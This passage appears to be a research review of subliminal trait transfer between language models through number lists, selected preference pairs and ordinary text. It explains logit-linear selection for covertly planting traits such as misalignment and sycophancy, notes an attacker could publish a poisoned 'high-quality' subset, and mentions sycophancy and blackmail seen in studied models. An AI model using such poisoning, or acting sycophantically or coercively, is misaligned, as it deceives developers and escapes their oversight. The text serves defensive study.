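The evidence from Tang and colleagues has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They trained controls for every combination of settings, but mostly in models that are tiny by current standards and cannot answer questions. Despite the enormous number of runs, the result for Pythia models that differ in both random weights and data order comes from only four base models, which the researchers combined in every possible way and trained with many settings. More runs make the estimate for those four models precise, but they provide little evidence about how another model would behave.

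In Pythia, the strongest cross-model effects appeared after very long training. Average transfer between different models was still rising after 25,000 steps, or twenty passes through the data, and by then the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer would normally stop training long before that. Control students had similar damage but didn't acquire the preference, so the damage alone doesn't produce it. Transfer was also statistically detectable much earlier, and in OLMo the training barely harmed the students' language ability. The long training therefore casts more doubt on the size of the Pythia effects than on their existence.

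The number-list controls are also flawed, because they trained on lists from a base model that usually wrote about ten numbers, while many of the trait teachers wrote only one or two. Students and controls therefore differed in the length of their training examples as well as in the trait. The specific rise in "dog" counts against length as the explanation, since shorter lists might be expected to shift a student's answers about many animals. A control trained on numbers from a teacher fine-tuned to prefer a different animal would address the problem more directly, because both teachers would have learned to stop early.

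All the positive results also concern simple preferences. Tang and colleagues extended their number-list experiments to trees and colours and found significant transfer between different models overall, though not for every tree in every setting. They had chosen animals that the untrained models already gave a fairly high probability, so the students only had to strengthen an existing tendency. Nobody has shown that an ability or a harmful trait passes between unrelated models through numbers. In the closest test of an ability, which used ordinary instructions instead of numbers, Dubiński and colleagues saw no improvement in letter counting when Nemotron learned from a Qwen teacher.

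### Why earlier experiments found nothing

The negative results are what one would expect if cross-model transfer is real but weak. Cloud and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's July 2025 summary that students with a different base model "do not reliably exhibit increased animal preference". Tang and colleagues would also usually have found no transfer if they had tested only one student whose base model differed from the teacher's in both random weights and training. About four in five such students failed to beat every control in Pythia, and nearly two in three failed in OLMo.

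The amount of data also matters. After training on a million lists, Llama gained roughly a twentieth as much as Qwen did from the same lists. Blank and colleagues trained on far fewer lists and saw a 66-point rise when teacher and student were both Qwen. If the same ratio had held there, a student from another model would have gained about three points, too little to distinguish from the drift that training on another model's numbers causes anyway.

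Most of the evidence now fits the view that traits transfer more strongly between models whose weights are more closely related. In the number-list experiments, copies of one checkpoint pass on preferences most strongly. Models with a common origin can pass on part of the effect, as the Pythia models with the same random initialization did and as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably did. Unrelated models pass on very little. In the OLMo models, however, a shared random initialization made no detectable difference, perhaps because training on different text had already removed the advantage.

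It is less clear whether strong and weak transfer have the same cause. The weak effect between unrelated models might be a remnant of the model-specific links that produce the strong effect within one model, or it might come from a few ordinary associations that most models share. Existing experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most urgent experiment is to repeat the Qwen-to-Llama test with proper controls. Researchers could make Qwen teachers that each love a different animal, such as cats, dogs or owls, train a few Llama students on each teacher's numbers, and ask every student about every animal. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* proposes this kind of student-by-animal grid for detecting subliminal learning. If each group of students moved mainly toward its own teacher's animal, general drift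 toward Qwen could not explain the result. Adding Llama teachers and Qwen students would show whether the direction of transfer matters.

To test for ordinary associations, researchers could ask a third, unrelated model to write numbers under the same cat prompt and note which numbers become more common in both its lists and Qwen's. They could then leave those numbers out of the Llama student's training loss and, in a separate run, leave out a random selection of the same size. If the transfer disappeared only in the first run, shared associations would be the likely cause. Training Llama on lists sampled at random from Qwen's number frequencies would test whether the prompts and the order of the numbers matter too.

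A third experiment would measure how transfer declines as two models diverge. Researchers could pretrain one small model, save copies at several points, and continue training each copy on two different streams of text. The resulting pairs would all have the same architecture and random start but differ in how much training they shared. The researchers would need to test transfer in both directions, and between each model and its own copies, to avoid mistaking a poor teacher or student for a mismatch between models. If transfer fell steadily with more separate training but levelled off above zero, the remaining transfer would show how much any two models can pass on without recent shared training.

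## Transfer between model families through ordinary text and preference data

Developers mostly train models on written answers or ranked pairs of answers, and few use lists of random numbers. A different base model gives much less protection against trait transfer with answers than with random numbers. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) planted traits in students just by choosing which pairs to keep from an existing dataset. The traits reached students from different model families, even though the teacher wrote none of the training text.

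### Choosing pairs of answers

Each entry in a preference dataset has a prompt p, a chosen answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. Developers use such data to make chat models more helpful, often with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(r⁺|p)/π₀(r⁺|p)) − log(π(r⁻|p)/π₀(r⁻|p))])

Here π gives the student's probabilities, π₀ gives those of its starting model, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A larger β keeps the student closer to its starting model. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's.

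Aden-Ali and colleagues call their method logit-linear selection. A teacher scores every pair with and without a trait prompt s, such as "You really love owls":

w = [log P(r⁺|p,s) − log P(r⁻|p,s)] − [log P(r⁺|p) − log P(r⁻|p)]

The score is positive if the trait prompt increases the teacher's preference for the chosen answer. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the trait prompt. Three pairs might score as follows, using invented numbers.

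| Question | Odds of chosen over rejected answer, no trait prompt | Odds with the owl prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I fall asleep faster? | 3 | 4 | ln(4/3) = 0.29 |
| How do I plan a budget? | 10 | 9 | ln(9/10) = −0.11 |
| How do I prune tomatoes? | 0.5 | 0.6 | ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 |

The sleep pair ranks highest. The budget pair ranks last, even though the teacher strongly prefers its chosen answer, because the owl prompt slightly weakens that preference.

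*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a set of lecture slides by Shetty (2026), describes experiments in which researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score Tulu 2.5, a general preference dataset, and kept the top tenth. For animal preferences, they removed every pair that mentioned the animal. When asked about budgeting, one student model still warned of "the elephant in the bushes", a large bill that could trample the whole plan. Some other students answered in a foreign language after training only on English, and others took on the persona of an evil ruler.

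### Why many weak signals add up

The method relies on an approximation called log-linearity:

log P(r|p,s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p,r)

Here φ(s) is a vector for the system prompt and ψ(p,r) is a vector for the user's prompt and the answer. Each has roughly 10,000 entries. Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, trace the idea to measurements by Golowich and colleagues, who found this structure in a range of modern language models but not in untrained ones.

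Substituting the approximation into the score gives

w ≈ v · [ψ(p,r⁺) − ψ(p,r⁻)], where v = φ(s) − φ(∅)

and ∅ stands for an empty system prompt. The vector v is the direction in which the owl prompt moves the model, and the bracket is the direction in which training on the pair pushes it. Selection therefore keeps the pairs that push most strongly along v.

A single pair's vector barely points along v. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with v, positive or negative. Suppose someone selects 25,000 pairs whose vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.01 with v, but are otherwise random. Their sum has a component of 250 along v. The components perpendicular to v mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √25,000 ≈ 158. The cosine between the sum and v is then about 0.85, although each pair's own cosine is typical of a random direction.

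Real answers are less random than this because they share other directions, such as helpfulness, which also add up. For this reason, Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on datasets with a single answer per prompt than on preference pairs, which cover more varied directions.

Log-linearity also leads to a result like the one-step theorem. The theory assumes that fine-tuning mainly changes φ(∅) and leaves ψ alone. Under that assumption, the first DPO step moves φ(∅) along the sum of the selected pairs' vectors. The step's inner product with v is proportional to the sum of the pairs' scores, which is positive because of how the pairs were selected.

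For a student from another family, the same calculation uses the student's own vectors and gives the sum of the scores that the student would give the selected pairs under the trait prompt. If that sum is positive, the first training step moves the student toward the trait. This is the transfer condition from the earlier section on the theorem, applied to preference pairs. Researchers could check it before training by scoring the pairs with the student.

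Aden-Ali and colleagues expect transfer between families because they assume that ψ is roughly the same in all models. But their formal guarantee, as Shetty informally states it, requires the teacher to be approximately the same as the student's starting model, so experiments are needed to determine whether the effect reaches an unrelated model.

### Evidence from unrelated students

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested this with a small teacher, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. They cut every answer in Tulu 2.5 to its first 20 tokens and had the teacher score 740,000 pairs. After adjusting the scores for length, they kept 25,000 pairs for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 25,000 for misalignment, using a prompt that described an evil AI.

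The students were a copy of the teacher and four unrelated models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Rnj-1. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked each student factual questions while the user suggested a right or wrong answer, and compared its accuracy in the two cases. To measure misalignment, they counted harmful answers to 35 open-ended questions. Both traits were stronger than in the untrained models and in students trained on 25,000 random pairs.

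The researchers also tried to detect the trait before training. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that makes a frozen model best fit the dataset. It first optimises arbitrary vectors in place of the prompt, then has the model put them into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data.

On the misalignment pairs, Qwen produced a prompt describing an entity "whose sole purpose is to spread misery and cause suffering". To score the prompts, the researchers had one language model predict a student's behaviour from each prompt and a second check the predictions against the real trait. On the sycophancy pairs, the best of three attempts scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for every student, although some attempts scored zero. Prompts from random pairs nearly always scored close to zero.

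Qwen could therefore detect sycophancy in pairs that an OLMo model had selected, which suggests that both models link the same features of the text to the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also recovered animal preferences from number lists, but in those tests the same model generated the lists and searched for the prompt. Running SALVE with Llama on Qwen's number lists would show whether Llama can detect the preference.

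*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews work by Draganov and colleagues in which poisoned data written in ordinary language also transferred traits between model families.

### Traits that pass without an attacker

In the selection experiments, researchers deliberately tried to plant a trait, but Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in the normal training of OLMo-3-7B. They objected to models' correct answers to factual questions and counted how often the models gave in. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%.

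In about half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. New pairs from the same two models also more than doubled the rate in Tülu-3-8B, which is built on Llama.

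The data contained almost nothing that resembled the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. Chosen answers were slightly less likely than rejected ones to agree with the user's stance (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Selecting pairs by their scores added only less than three percentage points over a random set, probably because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

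But the larger Qwen was also the better model, so the student may have learned to answer like a larger model, with sycophancy as a side effect. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation among students. However, both teachers in each pair came from the same family, and larger models tended to be more sycophantic. A cleaner comparison would use two copies of the same model, with only one prompted to be sycophantic.

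Students can also take on another model's name. Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, fine-tuned models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions after removing examples that named a model or lab. A version of OLMo-3-32B with no prior chat training claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of responses after fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on human-written ones. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little such effect.

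Zhong thinks a model can learn both how Claude writes and what it calls itself from the large amount of chatbot text in recent pretraining data. In support of this, students often claimed to be older, better-known versions instead of their actual teacher. After training on GPT-4o's answers, every base model except Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, claimed to be GPT significantly more often. When Zhong had Sonnet 4's answers rewritten in "caveman" style, the effect almost vanished in two of three models. Each setting had only one training run, but the largest differences are hard to attribute to chance. The student apparently needs pretraining text about Claude to acquire this trait, but doesn't need to share Claude's weights.

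Style may not fully explain the transfer. In a follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, some models wrote text imitating others. Students trained on that text picked up the imitated style but leaned toward the identity of the model that wrote it.

### Is this the same phenomenon?

According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Shah and colleagues use the term "covert influence" to cover number lists, poisoned answers and selected preference pairs. In each case, a student model acquires a trait from data that shows little or no sign of it.

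Syla and Li explain number lists and preference pairs with the same formula. Lists written under the owl prompt are, on average, more probable with that prompt than without it, so they also point slightly along v. Training adds up these small effects over many lists, just as it does over many selected pairs.

The settings also respond similarly to changes in training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that low-rank LoRA transferred traits more strongly than full fine-tuning did, not only with numbers but also with poisoned answers and preference pairs, though rank mattered less in those two settings. A larger β also strengthened transfer with preference pairs. This is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because these changes could help a student learn any faint but consistent pattern, whatever its source.

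Number lists transfer traits between model families, but much more weakly than text does, which is evidence against a single phenomenon. If ψ were the same in every model for every kind of text, number lists should transfer traits as easily as preference pairs do. That assumption must therefore fail for at least some of the faint links between numbers and animals. This is a little surprising, because Golowich and colleagues found that some linear relationships hold across models even for nonsense text. One possible reason is that log-linearity is only approximate, and the links between owls and particular numbers may be small enough to fall within its error.

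Ordinary text contains many more cues that unrelated models interpret similarly, such as the extra mentions of feathers in the earlier example. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Conmy, Casademunt and colleagues attribute the effect of poisoned answers across model families to faint cues like these.

The two views are compatible if the student learns in the same way in both cases but the models match for different reasons. A shared base model makes teacher and student respond alike to almost any data, including numbers, while models without one respond alike only where pretraining taught them similar associations. This seems the best reading of the evidence, although hints in the data do not obviously explain why English preference pairs would make a student answer in another language.

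A direct test would train students that share the teacher's base model and unrelated students on two datasets for the same trait, one of number lists and one of preference pairs. If the students that share the base model picked up the trait much more strongly than the others from numbers, but only slightly more from preference pairs, the difference would be due to what the two datasets contain. Researchers could also ask unrelated models to guess the trait from the selected pairs, to see how clearly the pairs express it.

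### Is a different base model a safeguard?

Using a different base model helps protect against signals like those in number lists, but it is unreliable against ordinary text. Some traits do not transfer through text. After training on Claude's answers, the chat version of Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, but Zhong found that it did not adopt Claude's positions on sensitive questions about China. Letter counting also failed to transfer from Qwen to Nemotron, as described in an earlier section. But a developer cannot assume that a harmful trait will not transfer, since misalignment passed between families through selected pairs.

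Selection would also be useful to an attacker. A teacher with a billion weights was enough to influence students seven or eight times its size, and the attacker would not need to know which model the victim planned to train. They could publish the selected part of a real dataset as a "high-quality" subset. Every answer in it would be genuine, so checking the examples one by one might reveal nothing.

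Developers also need to know a model's ancestry, which its name may not reveal. Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have different makers, but Tülu-3-8B is derived from Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer who paired them as teacher and student would have less protection against trait transfer than if the models were unrelated.

Filtering is a poor substitute for this protection. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing undesirable examples from supervised fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three "hereditary traits" of a Gemini model that had received only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Other models did not have these traits.

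The Gemini work is important because it studies a major commercial model, not one trained to prefer owls for an experiment. But a trait could survive filtering because the remaining answers contain faint hints that any student might learn from, or because they carry patterns that affect only models related to the teacher. The filter's failure does not show which is responsible, so it is not evidence that a different base model would have helped.

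Researchers could test whether transfer depends on a shared base model by training a related student and an unrelated one on the same filtered answers, each with its own control. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* explores how students inherit traits from teachers in open models, using teachers such as Gemma-3-27B, which expresses negative emotion unusually often. It lists a shared base model among the design choices that matter, because of subliminal learning.

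Blank, Ying and colleagues suggest that the models writing chosen and rejected answers should be about equally sycophantic, which developers could arrange by drawing answers from a large pool of models. Developers could also run SALVE on a dataset before training, but a clean result would not prove the data safe. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested it on number lists from teachers with a steering vector, only 22 of 108 runs produced a prompt that named the animal. If someone offers a subset of a public dataset, training a second student on a random subset of the same size would help show whether the selection had changed the model's behaviour.
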